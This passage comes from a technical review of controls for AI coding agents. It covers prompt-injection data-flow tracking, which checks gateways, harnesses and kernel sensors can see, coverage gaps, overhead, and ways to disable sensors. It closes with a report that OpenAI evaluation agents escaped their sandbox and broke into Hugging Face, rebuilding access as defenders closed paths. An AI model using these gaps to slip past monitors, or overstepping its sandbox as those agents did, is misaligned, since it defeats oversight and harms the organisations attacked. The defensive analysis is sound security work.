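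In replays of recorded coding-agent runs, Tether stopped all 344 attacks in its scope, but also 4.7 per cent of 1,590 harmless runs. Some of those false alarms came from searches that opened many files, including a secret one. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model approves commands, stopped 91.6 per cent of the same attacks and 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs.

The scope excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but can't follow. More than a fifth of the replayable runs in each benchmark needed a judgement about content that no such monitor can make. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy on runs from the benchmarks, so results with a new policy would probably be worse.

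### Where labels lose the trail

A monitor outside the model can't follow labels through it. When `cat` prints the token, the harness sends the text to the model service, which returns the next tool call as new text. The monitor can't determine which parts of the reply depend on the token, on the ticket or on neither.

Kairos checks whether the same text appears in what the agent reads and what it sends, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Labeling everything the agent does after it reads something untrusted would be more cautious, but Hempel and colleagues reject this because Kairos would then defer nearly every action after the first such read. Text matching fails if the agent changes the text, so Hempel and colleagues assume, in their claims about which actions get through, that the agent doesn't do so deliberately.

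*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of flow that exact matching can miss. An agent may paraphrase a confidential patient note in a memo. A web page may lead the agent to choose a different tool without any of the page's text appearing in the call. Or the agent may save a note in one session and use it days later.

NeuroTaint searches the agent's log after the run for flows from earlier sources to suspicious calls. It compares each suspicious call with those sources by exact text, partial overlap and similarity of meaning. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral. It also saves labels with the agent's stored notes so that a later session can recover the labels.

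Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of them with a real flow, around the flows that NeuroTaint looks for. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Most of the missed flows had passed through repeated paraphrasing or stored notes. On an existing benchmark of unsafe actions, the two systems performed almost equally.

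The answer to the question about a neutral source is also only a model's opinion, and the model rates its own confidence in it. In the ticket example, NeuroTaint could give an analyst evidence that the malicious ticket led to the outside connection, but only after the data had left.

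## Which agent actions each kind of control can check

NeuroTaint works from an agent's log, FIDES from its tool calls, and Tether and ActPlane from system calls. Each can check only the actions that reach it, so even a perfect rule misses actions that bypass it.

Ideally, every access to a protected object passes through the check that governs it. Security engineers call this complete mediation, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies the principle to agents, mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses the check, so a control also depends on whatever isolates the agent.

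Developers can easily overestimate how much of an agent's activity their system checks. *Governed MCP* (2026), a paper about an operating system that checks agents' tool calls, withdraws an earlier claim that the system checked all 123 paths. The new claim covers two kinds of call, and the paper discloses six paths at the system call level that the system doesn't check yet.

### Four places to put a control

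An operator can check an agent's actions at a gateway, in the harness's permission system, in a policy engine inside the agent's process, or in the kernel. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) and *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) both compare these positions. AARM is a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they run. The table combines the two comparisons.

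| Position | What it can read | What it never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Names, arguments and results of the tool calls sent through it | Actions that don't go through it, and the user's request unless the harness passes it on |
| Harness permissions | Tool name, arguments and session | What a program does once the harness has started it |
| Policy engine in the agent's process | Arguments of a call, and possibly the whole conversation | Calls from code that its developers didn't connect to it |
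| Kernel | File paths, network addresses, programs and their ancestry | Tool name, session and the user's request |

The two accounts differ on what the policy engine can read. Toyoda and colleagues say it can read only the argument values, not even the tool's name. Errico assumes that developers build it into the agent's code, where it can read the original request, the conversation and the agent's memory. The difference probably arises from where developers attach the engine.

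Suppose the ticket agent fetches tickets from a tool server through a gateway and runs shell commands itself. The gateway receives the malicious ticket because it relays the server's reply, but it receives nothing from steps 3 to 5. The harness's permission check receives the command that prints the token file, along with the session in which the model requested it. A kernel hook receives the path of the token file whichever program opens it, but has no record of any ticket.

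Two controls that receive the same action get different information about it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) compares a guard that checks tool calls with a sandbox that restricts what running tools can access. When a tool reads a file, the guard gets the path as the model wrote it, while the sandbox acts on the file the path leads to. For a web request, the guard can read the message, but the sandbox gets only the destination.

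### Fifteen paths and eight designs

Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect. Two AI models worked with the researchers to propose and review candidate paths. The list reflects considered judgement and has not been proven complete.

They then defined eight designs: no control, three gateway setups, harness permissions with and without a gateway, a policy engine inside the agent's process, and a control in the kernel. For each design, they worked out which paths cross the point where the control makes its decisions. The table groups the paths into six classes and counts only those that a design always checks.

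| Class of path | Paths | Basic gateway | Gateway for all tool servers | Harness permissions | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to tool servers | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Work inside the harness's process | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Programs that the harness starts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Other connections | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Delegated or deferred work | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effects without an ordinary tool call | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
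| Total | 15 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

A policy engine inside the agent's process checks the same five paths as harness permissions. Whether some other paths are checked depends on the setup. For instance, harness permissions apply to a sub-agent only if it shares the main agent's permission system or inherits its settings.

Toyoda and colleagues count five paths that no design outside the kernel can check, so an operator can't cover them by combining gateways, harness permissions and policy engines. The number may be four, because one of the five is file operations by the harness's built-in tools, and a harness can inspect a call to such a tool before running it. The harness in Singh and Srinivasa's tests did this when it refused writes to protected files.

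An action counts as "checked" if it passes a point where a control could apply a rule, even if the rule has little information to use. The kernel's 13 checked actions include calls to tool servers, which cross the kernel as messages on a pipe or a network connection. A control there can't read the tool's name from the system call.

Toyoda and colleagues sorted existing products into the eight designs. Most fell into the narrower ones, and gateways were the largest group. ActPlane was the only control they found that makes its decisions about agents in the kernel. That count is too low because Tetragon, which they list as a monitoring tool, can also block actions.

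### Comparing a control's records with a kernel sensor

A control's own log can't show what the control missed. Toyoda and colleagues therefore built guardscope, a test framework that compares the log with the events from a separate Tracee sensor in the kernel. A test runs as follows:

1. The framework starts the harness, the control and the sensor, then attempts an action that the control's policy forbids. It begins measuring only after the control has refused the action and logged the refusal. Otherwise a control that was still starting up would appear to miss actions.
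2. It replays 15 fixed actions through the harness without a model, so every run contains the same actions.
3. It matches the control's decisions with the sensor's events. An action that took effect without a decision counts as bypassed. If the control claims to have refused an action, the framework verifies that the sensor recorded no sign of it.

The sensor has no information about tool calls, so they carry an identifier that the control copies into its log. For the other actions, the framework relies on a known target, such as a particular file or address.

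The 15 actions cover only four of the 15 paths. Seven actions are calls to tool servers, some over HTTP and some to a local server. The other eight are file writes, process starts, credential reads and direct network connections that don't pass through the harness's permission system. The results for the remaining 11 paths come from analysis alone.

For the gateway designs, the researchers used a module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. As predicted, the basic gateway recorded decisions only for tool calls over HTTP. When the researchers also blocked direct connections, two network actions failed, and sensor data confirmed that they hadn't taken effect. Together, harness permissions and a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. The basic gateway produced the same counts with a second harness, which suggests that the gateway's position determined the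 result.

### What ActPlane checked

For the kernel design, Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane on a kernel chosen because ActPlane had failed to load on others.

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Checked and allowed | 6 |
| Checked and denied | 1 |
| Not checked | 8 |

ActPlane denied one action, a process start, by killing the process. The unchecked actions were all seven tool calls and one network action of a kind that ActPlane's developers say it doesn't cover.

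According to the analysis, a kernel control could have checked all 15, because all four tested paths cross the kernel. But ActPlane attaches only to process starts and exits, file operations and the opening of connections, and these hooks didn't cover the messages between the harness and its tool servers. The 13 paths are therefore an upper limit for kernel controls, and a product that lacks some of the necessary hooks will check fewer. Toyoda and colleagues write that their runs confirmed the analysis for every design, but for the kernel this is true only of the upper limit.

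More hooks would narrow the gap, but the control would still have to recognise a tool call in the bytes that a connection hook delivers, which may be encrypted. Missed calls matter less if the tool server runs on the same machine within the agent's process tree, because ActPlane can then check the files the server opens, even though it didn't check the request. It can't do this for a remote server.

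The figures measure coverage, not the quality of the decisions. A control with a badly written policy could check all 15 actions and allow every one. One correct denial is also far too little to judge how well ActPlane enforces its rules. Zheng and colleagues' own tests are better evidence of that.

### Is the kernel a backstop or the main control?

Errico's specification gives the kernel a supporting role. It divides actions into four categories:

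- forbidden actions, which a system always blocks
- actions that the policy allows but the context makes suspicious
- actions that the policy normally denies but the context justifies
- actions that the system should hold because it can't decide yet

A kernel control can enforce the first category with fixed lists of paths and addresses. The other three depend on what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far. If an agent deletes database records, for example, the kernel can't access the user's request to clean up test data. Errico rates kernel controls as hardest to bypass but poorest in context. Under the specification, a vendor can't claim conformance with a kernel control alone and should use it as a backstop behind a control with more context.

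Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, argue that enforcement has to happen in the operating system because all execution paths are visible there. In their test, the tool-level monitors caught almost none of the violations hidden inside a program that looked harmless.

Guardscope supports Zheng and colleagues' case for placing controls in the kernel, where a control can reach 13 paths, compared with five for harness permissions. But a control in the kernel doesn't necessarily check every action, and ActPlane missed eight of 15 in the measured run. That result is consistent with the paper by Zheng and colleagues, which claims only that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a hook it has installed.

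Errico is right that the kernel lacks the tool call, the session and the request, and guardscope's analysis supports this. ActPlane and ContractWarden, both published after the specification, use labels to track whether an agent is sending data out after reading a sensitive file, so Errico's claim that the kernel can't determine this is too strong. They do this without any knowledge of the user's intent, so they can't determine whether the user wanted the data sent.

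The specification is also too lenient towards gateways. It lets a gateway conform on its own and rates gateways as hard to bypass, although Errico lists direct web requests, local files and shell commands among the things they don't cover. To verify that a system intercepts actions, a tester submits an action that the policy forbids and confirms that it doesn't run. A gateway that checks one path in 15 could pass, because the test doesn't cover actions that never reach the gateway. Guardscope's comparison with a kernel sensor would add that check.

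This matters to buyers because vendors already advertise conformance. Errico developed the specification at Vanta, which sells compliance software. His April post, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (2026), reports that three companies had achieved conformance and again describes the kernel as a backstop. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* now develops the specification and could still add a coverage test.

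### Bringing context to the kernel

Some recent designs pass information from the harness to the system call level, which weakens the argument that a control there must work without context.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts a tool's system calls before the kernel executes them. A language model judges whether each access is necessary and safe, given the agent's task and the current tool call, so the system's decisions are only as reliable as that judgement. The system stores each verdict and reuses it if the same request recurs during the run. It can block one harmful access and let the rest of the tool's work continue. For the ticket agent, the model could take into account that writing a summary doesn't require `cat` to open a token file.

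*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes an earlier check, made on the tool call, that uses the agent's identity and the source of its inputs to produce a list of permitted system calls. eBPF programs load this list before the tool's process starts and apply it to the tool and its child processes. The kernel can enforce the list without interpreting the agent's purpose, but the list must already include every system call the tool legitimately needs.

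Missing information limits both approaches. Kairos receives every file change and web request from the agent's virtual machine, but Hempel and colleagues note that Kairos can only estimate where data came from and that nobody can fully specify the user's intent in advance.

### What a second layer adds

In guardscope's runs, harness permissions checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15, which shows why Toyoda and colleagues recommend pairing a control in the harness with one in the kernel, though they tested the two only in separate runs. Harness permissions also cover work that stays in the harness's own memory and never reaches the kernel.

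Adding a gateway to harness permissions brought no such gain, because both controls received tool calls and the gateway only checked the same requests again. The second check can still help if one control has a faulty rule.

Layered controls can also remove some of the routes through which an agent can act, which leaves fewer actions to check. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes a seven-layer design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. The agent's pod can connect only to the cluster's name service, the gateway and the model, while tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials. If the company built its ticket agent this way, the pod would contain no cloud token for `cat` to print, and the network would block `curl`'s connection. A rule in the Kubernetes API also restricts changes to the cluster, even if someone steals an agent's token and bypasses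 the gateway. Narasimha reports no measurements, so it is unknown how much the design interferes with useful work.

Singh and Srinivasa measured that drawback for a smaller combination of layers and found that one layer can undo another's protection. They ran a coding agent on small tasks, some of which required uploading a report. A strict sandbox without network access prevented all the harm they measured, but it also blocked the uploads, so the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another.

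Singh and Srinivasa then added a component outside the sandbox that sent the agent's requests if the guard approved them. The uploads worked again, but some secrets leaked too, because the guard approved the destination without checking the content. Each layer followed its own rules. A count of blocked calls would have missed the leak, but the researchers caught it by recording what the receiving server got.

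A content check that allowed only messages exactly matching an approved report stopped both attack runs, but it also refused both harmless reports that were formatted differently. A version that standardised the formatting before comparing the messages let the harmless reports through and still refused the attacks, though that result comes from only four runs with one model.

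## Running sensors and blocking in production

After choosing its controls, a company has to run them every day on machines that also do other work. A sensor takes processor time, a wrong rule can stop a legitimate job, and a kernel update can prevent the sensor from starting. The sensor also needs protection, because it has high privileges and may store copies of customers' messages.

### Measured slowdowns

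The table shows how much four tools slowed down test workloads. In each case, the tool's own developers did the measuring.

| Tool | Workload | Runs | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | A coding agent explores a repository, writes code, compiles a project | 3 each | 3.4%, 4.9%, 0.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| AgentLoupe | The same kinds of task | 5 each | 4.5%, 8.0%, 7.7% | Bao and colleagues |
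| ActPlane, 32 rules | Replay of 68 agent tool actions | 3 | 1.9% | Zheng and colleagues |
| ActPlane, 32 rules | Linux kernel build | 3 | 6.5% | Zheng and colleagues |
| ActPlane, 100 rules | Linux kernel build | 3 | Up to 8.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| eBPF-PATROL | Redis (a database), NGINX (a web server), a processor test | Not stated | 2.1%, 2.5%, 1.8% | Ghimire and colleagues |

The table doesn't rank the tools, because the machines and workloads differed. Small differences also mean little when a live model takes part, because the model may need more turns in one run than in the next. Bao and colleagues ran AgentSight on their own machine and measured slowdowns of 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 per cent for the three kinds of task. The slowdown for writing code was about half that in AgentSight's own test, and the slowdown for compiling was four times as large. In another of their setups, compiling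 was 0.1 per cent faster with a sensor than without one, which can only be noise.

Tracking data flow slows programs more than recording events does. With its labels switched off, AgentLoupe slowed two of the three tasks by 1.7 and 3.1 per cent and did not slow compiling (−0.1 per cent), so all of compiling's slowdown came from the labels. The labels added under 2 seconds to compiling and nearly 5 to each of the other tasks, but compiling had the largest increase as a share of running time. Bao and colleagues' statement that compiling keeps the overhead of labels to a minimum is therefore true only in seconds. ContractWarden, which also tracks data flow, slowed file-heavy programs by 12 to 62 per cent.

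None of these measurements covers Falco, Tetragon or Tracee. Ghimire and colleagues put Falco's overhead above 3 per cent and Tracee's below, but they give no measurements for either and leave out Tetragon. They also say Tracee has no network awareness, although it has predefined network events. Since they developed a competing tool, a company choosing a sensor would learn more from timing its own workload under each one, with rules that cover the same actions, than from their comparison.

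### Why model calls hide most of the cost

Each time a program opens a file, ActPlane computes a short code from the path, looks it up in a map and goes through the active rules. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the median time to open a file rose with the number of rules:

| Rules | Time to open a file |
|---|---|
| ActPlane not running | 0.58 microseconds |
| 1 | 1.24 microseconds |
| 32 | 6.92 microseconds |
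| 100 | 13.40 microseconds |

Each additional rule added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds. Writing to a file took less than one microsecond even with 100 rules. Starting a program took 317 microseconds instead of 248, a much smaller relative increase because starting a program is already slow.

With 100 rules, opening a file takes 23 times as long, but that adds only 12.8 microseconds per file, so a user would notice the delay only if the agent opened a great many files. The median harmless session in King and colleagues' recordings opened 633 files, which would add about 8 milliseconds to the whole session. Zheng and colleagues put a single model response at 2 to 10 seconds. The agent spends most of its time waiting for these responses, and the sensor does little work during that time.

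Zheng and colleagues say that the time added to a whole tool call is five to six orders of magnitude less than a model turn takes. This fits a call that starts one program and opens a few files. For a call that searches 10,000 files, the added time would be about 0.13 seconds, only one or two orders of magnitude less than a model turn. A kernel build slows down more because it keeps starting programs and opening files and never waits for a model.

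No rule fired in any of these ActPlane tests, so the figures leave out the overhead of a refusal and of whatever the agent does next. They are also a poor guide to delays in other services on the machine. Some hooks run for every process, and a busy database in another pod has no model calls to hide the delay. Operators should therefore time those services as well as the agent.

### What a false block costs

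A false block can make a job fail or degrade its result without a visible error. If a rule wrongly denies the harness access to its token file, some ticket summaries fail, and others may omit an attachment with no indication that it is missing. The session detector discussed earlier raises roughly 25 false alarms a day, compared with one or two real attacks. If the company let it stop sessions automatically, each false alarm would break a job.

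An agent may also keep trying after a false block. Each attempt uses another model response, and the agent may find a workaround that is worse than the original action. Explaining the refusal makes this less likely. The harness can also count refusals and hand the task to a person after, say, three for the same action.

When agents help release software, a false block can hold up other people's work. Suppose a rule requires tests before every commit but names a test command that the project no longer uses. The rule then stops every commit by the agent, including an urgent security fix.

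A broader response does more damage. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep checking whether a protected machine is still in its approved state. If the machine fails a behaviour check, the organisation stops trusting it, for example by cutting off its access to encryption keys or blocking its traffic. A single unexpected program could then stop a whole workload, whereas a kernel hook would have blocked only one action.

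### From recording to warning to blocking

To limit this damage, operators usually let a new rule record events first, then raise warnings, and only then block. Spina and colleagues' framework includes the middle stage as a "learn mode", in which the system logs unexpected behaviour but leaves the workload's access in place while operators refine the rules. Checks on firmware and container images can only pass or fail. This makes sense because an image either matches its approved version or doesn't, while an unfamiliar program may be legitimate work on an unusual ticket.

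For the rule on the ticket agent's token file, the stages could be:

1. For a month, the sensor records which programs open the file.
2. The team writes the rule and runs it with warnings only. It counts the jobs that the rule would have stopped and finds out why.
3. The rule blocks in one pod, and later in all of them.

The first two stages need to last long enough to include rare work, such as a monthly report. A new model or harness can change which programs the agent starts, so the team should go back to warnings after a major update. A lack of warnings doesn't prove that the rule works, but the team can check the rule by attempting a harmless action that it forbids, as guardscope does before each test.

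In ActPlane's language, changing one word moves a rule through these stages, from `notify` to `block` or `kill`. Zheng and colleagues consider `block` suitable when an agent writes to the wrong directory, because the agent can correct itself and continue. They reserve `kill` for cases such as a compromised agent writing outside its permitted area, where the process should not be allowed to look for another route.

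Some rules can skip most of the waiting. For example, a rule against reading the machine's password hashes will rarely break anything. A company may also decide to accept more false blocks for an action that nobody can undo, such as sending data to an unfamiliar address.

### Who may grant an exception

Every blocking rule eventually needs exceptions. The one false alarm in Ghimire and colleagues' tests came from a diagnostic script that used the debugging interface `ptrace`, and they resolved it by adjusting the policy. An exception limited to that script in one pod, with an expiry date, does little harm, but allowing `ptrace` everywhere would make the rule useless.

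ActPlane lets the agent withdraw only the rules it wrote, so that it can't exempt itself from the others. Spina and colleagues apply the same idea to people. In their framework, the platform's vendor fixes the approved versions of the kernel, operating system and monitoring software, and a customer's administrators can't override them. This is meant to stop an insider with valid credentials from approving a tampered kernel or sensor. The application's operator sets the rules for how the application behaves.

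A software company could divide the work similarly. The support team knows which programs the ticket agent needs, so it could approve a new file converter. Only the security team could exempt a program from the token rule or change the sensor. Someone with that authority also has to be available at night, or the support team will soon ask for a permanent exception.

### Kernel compatibility

A tested rule can't run if the sensor doesn't load. Toyoda and colleagues report trying ActPlane on three kernels for guardscope. It loaded on version 6.17 but not on 6.8 or 7.0, so neither upgrading nor staying with an older kernel would have been a reliable fix. They don't explain the failures. ActPlane's developers had tested it on version 6.15.

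Even on the kernel where it worked, ActPlane loaded in what Toyoda and colleagues call tracepoint mode. ActPlane normally uses security hooks to block actions before they happen, and tracepoints to observe actions and kill processes afterwards. In this test it probably couldn't block anything in advance, which would fit with its only denial being a kill. An operator therefore needs to check both that the sensor has started and which of its functions are working.

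eBPF-PATROL assumes Linux 5.8 or later, and AgentLoupe needs 5.17 or later for the kernel function that lets it search messages in a loop. AgentLoupe's system call hooks are written for x86-64 processors, so it would need changes to run on cloud providers' Arm machines.

Cloud providers regularly release new machine images, which may contain a new kernel. It makes sense to upgrade one machine first, attempt a forbidden action in a test pod, and check that it is both blocked and logged before upgrading the rest. If the test fails, the operator has to choose between running without the sensor and staying on the old kernel, which may have known security flaws. Moving the agents to machines that keep the old kernel for a few days limits both risks.

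### When the control itself stops working

A control fails open if it allows actions when it stops working, and fails closed if it blocks them. Kyverno, a policy engine for Kubernetes, can check requests to create or change resources in a cluster. The setting `failurePolicy: Ignore` makes this check fail open, because Kubernetes then accepts requests unchecked when Kyverno doesn't respond. *Kyverno End User Threat Model and Hardening Guide, by ControlPlane* (Zhao, 2026) lists this setting among the misconfigurations that cause the most significant risks.

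Spina and colleagues describe an arrangement that fails closed. An organisation can issue and renew a workload's credentials only while its machine passes the checks. If the checking service fails, the workload keeps running until its current credentials expire, then loses access to other services, even if nobody has attacked it.

If an eBPF sensor's user-space process crashes, its blocking rules fail open, meaning they stop blocking actions, unless the operator has pinned the eBPF programs. Pinned programs keep blocking actions under the last rules they received, but nobody can update those rules until the process restarts.

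The choice can differ between workloads on the same machine. Ticket summaries can usually wait an hour, so the harness of the agent that writes them could stop running tool calls when the sensor's regular signal stops. A payment service on the same machine could continue. An agent that repairs outages is a harder case, because failing closed could keep it from fixing the fault that stopped the sensor.

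### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows sensor, part of which ran as a driver inside the Windows kernel. The update was a data file for detecting attacks. One entry in the file referred to a 21st input value, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, so the driver read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing on restart, and administrators had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

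eBPF's verifier is designed to prevent this kind of error, but it checks the program and not the rules that the program applies. A perfectly valid eBPF program could receive a faulty list and refuse every outgoing connection on every machine at once. The kernels would keep running, but most of the company's services would not.

The verifier can also have bugs. The Linux Foundation's *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF* reports that an outside audit found a vulnerability in the verifier, which developers have since fixed. The auditors also recommended simplifying its complex functions and documenting what it enforces. In June 2024, a few weeks before the Windows outage, Red Hat warned that CrowdStrike's eBPF-based sensor could crash one version of Red Hat's Linux kernel. Customers needed a newer kernel to fix the problem.

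After the outage, CrowdStrike began to release such data files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. In 2025 Microsoft announced a preview of a system that lets security products run outside the Windows kernel. Operators of eBPF sensors can likewise test rule files and release them gradually, as they would new software. They also need a way to withdraw a rule even if it has cut the machine off from the network.

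### Attacks on the sensor

A sensor is an obvious target for anyone who wants to avoid detection. ControlPlane's *eBPF Foundation Security Threat Model* (2024) offers guidance to organisations that use eBPF-based security tools where security is critical. NSA's *Threat Model*, from a project to protect such tools, lists ways a privileged user could interfere with one, including killing or debugging its user-space process, changing its maps and deleting its pinned programs.

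Several of the tools discussed here aren't designed to withstand such an attacker. Ghimire and colleagues assume that the kernel, the verifier and the sensor are all secure. Zheng and colleagues exclude attackers who have taken over the kernel or the right to load eBPF programs. These assumptions are reasonable for a ticket agent that runs without special privileges, since it would need another flaw to gain such privileges, but not for an agent that manages its own machine as an administrator.

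Fuhriman (2026) points out in *MITRE's New Framework* that the verifier checks a program only once, when the sensor loads it. An attacker with full control of the machine could change the program later while the logs still look normal. Fuhriman also says his company, Invary, tested systems where malicious activity went undetected because someone had silently disabled the program that logged system calls. He doesn't say how many systems this affected, and he cites no real case to support his claim that attackers already exploit this weakness. Invary sells software for checking running kernels and helped develop the framework he recommends.

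That framework is the *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* by Spina and colleagues. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, released the draft in July with Invary, the company Fr0ntierX and the University of Kansas. MITRE invited comments until the end of August, so the design may still change.

The framework divides the checks into three layers: the hardware and firmware, the software that the machine loads, and the running system. For the running system, Spina and colleagues propose comparing important kernel data, such as the table of system calls and the list of loaded modules, with approved values. By default, the check repeats every 60 seconds. The attack on the ticket agent takes 51 seconds, so it could fit between two checks.

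Spina and colleagues acknowledge that comparing these tables doesn't reveal hooks that a privileged attacker adds to kernel functions. They ask products either to list all active hooks and compare them with the expected ones, or to disclose the gap. Sensors attach hooks too, so the expected list changes with every sensor update. Fuhriman places the integrity of eBPF programs in this layer, but the framework's list of kernel evidence has no separate entry for them. In this layer, the framework mainly treats eBPF as a way to collect evidence.

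The framework also applies only to confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a workload's memory even from the cloud provider's software. For an ordinary pod, a simpler precaution is to trigger a harmless test event every few minutes and raise an alarm if it doesn't reach the log. This would reveal a disabled sensor but not one altered to hide particular events. Sending records off the machine immediately also helps, because an attacker who later takes over the machine can't delete the records already sent.

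### Secrets and personal data in captured prompts

The log itself can also be worth stealing. AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy model traffic before encryption, so they record whatever the agent read and wrote. In the ticket example, that includes customers' names, addresses and complaints. After `cat` prints the token in step 3, the harness adds the output to the next prompt and the sensor copies that prompt, so the log also contains the stolen token. The same request may contain the harness's key for the model service, since programs usually send such keys with the prompt.

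AgentLoupe also stores its records in a database and displays them in a web interface, and both tools send their traces to a second language model. If another company hosts that model, it receives customers' data too. AgentLoupe puts an interaction and all those linked to it into a single prompt, so if two customers' tickets passed through the same notes file, assessing one could also send the other to the model. Neither Bao and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues describe a step that removes secrets first.

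Under EU data protection law, a ticket that the sensor copies into a security log is still personal data, so the company needs a legal basis and a time limit for keeping it. Investigators want to keep it longer, since they may discover an attack months later and need the prompt that started it. One compromise is to delete prompts after a few weeks and keep process, file and network events for longer, although file names and commands can contain personal data too.

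The company can also capture less data. The sensor could record kernel events for all pods but prompts only for agents that read text from outsiders. A filter could mask anything that looks like a credential before the sensor saves it, though it would miss credentials in unfamiliar formats and secrets in ordinary sentences.

Spina and colleagues' framework keeps raw evidence inside the protected environment and sends out only a signed verdict. A company could similarly run the triage model on its own machines, give analysts the model's assessment, and release the full prompt only when an investigator asks for it, keeping a record of who asked.

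If a credential ends up in the log, someone has to replace it. This is less urgent for short-lived credentials such as the pod's token, which expires after 24 hours. A password that a customer typed into a ticket stays valid until the customer changes it.

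## How unauthorised actions by AI agents were detected in practice

Most detection results so far come from tests in which researchers knew when an attack would start. In July 2026, OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face had to detect an attack without knowing that. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, with agents that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the agents gained access anyway and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

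Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing anything about the intruder, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had to notice what its own agents were doing, and its staff connected them to the intrusion only on 20 July, although they had seen signs of trouble since May.

### The alarm at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of an intrusion by AI agents to a language model that sorts the company's security telemetry, the records of activity on its systems, and separates likely attacks from daily noise. Several signals, taken together, revealed the intrusion. The case shows that model triage can detect an attack by AI agents, but one success is weak evidence of overall accuracy. The disclosure doesn't list the signals, give the usual number of false alarms, or specify whether the telemetry came from kernel sensors, cloud logs or both.

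Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", without giving a time. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the first leak of confidential data from a Hugging Face machine to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the first command that an agent ran there to 16:07. If "this week" began on Monday, Hugging Face detected the intrusion at least 43 hours after the first leak. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one pod to administrator-level access in several clusters, so they had probably gained most of their access before they were detected.

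The weekend may have contributed to the delay. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks down the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed by day:

| Day | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 |

The agents spent Thursday and Friday mostly on preparations outside Hugging Face. Of the actions from Saturday onwards, 91 per cent took place at the weekend. After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". That wording suggests that weekend alerts used to take longer to reach a person, although the company doesn't say so.

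### What ended the intrusion

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. If so, the defenders had started responding before the last reconstructed action, at 14:14 UTC on Monday.

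The attack may also have been subsiding on its own. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents had reached the end of their evaluation runs by Sunday morning, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. The agents had also found little that helped with their tasks. The number of actions halved between Saturday and Sunday, before the earliest likely time of detection.

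It is therefore unclear how much of the decline the defenders caused. An attacker whose runs had no fixed end might have kept going.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

After the alarm, Hugging Face ran analysis agents, also based on language models, over a log of more than 17,000 events to establish what the intruder had done. The agents built a timeline, collected traces that could identify the intruder elsewhere, listed the credentials it had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It doesn't say in its disclosure how often the analysis agents made mistakes.

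Hugging Face followed up on 27 July with a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* gives the total as about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters. The first action dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

The timeline could start this early because Hugging Face worked from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, apparently the outside machine that the agent had used as its base. The total therefore doesn't show how many of the actions Hugging Face's own sensors had recorded. Few victims can expect to obtain the attacker's records, and a company with only its own telemetry might have ended up with a much less complete timeline.

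The log is also incomplete because Hugging Face counts only the actions it could recover. Its first disclosure mentions "tens of thousands" of automated actions. A victim can undercount the attackers too, because many agents sharing tools and credentials can look like one. Hugging Face's timeline describes one autonomous agent driven by several OpenAI models, while Wijk and colleagues, who had access to OpenAI's records, counted about 700 agents involved.

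Hugging Face concludes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that such agents greatly increase both the evidence defenders have to interpret and the paths an attacker can try (quoted in Willison, 2026). On the Saturday, the reconstructed log averages more than five actions a minute.

### Why Hugging Face ran the analysis on its own machines

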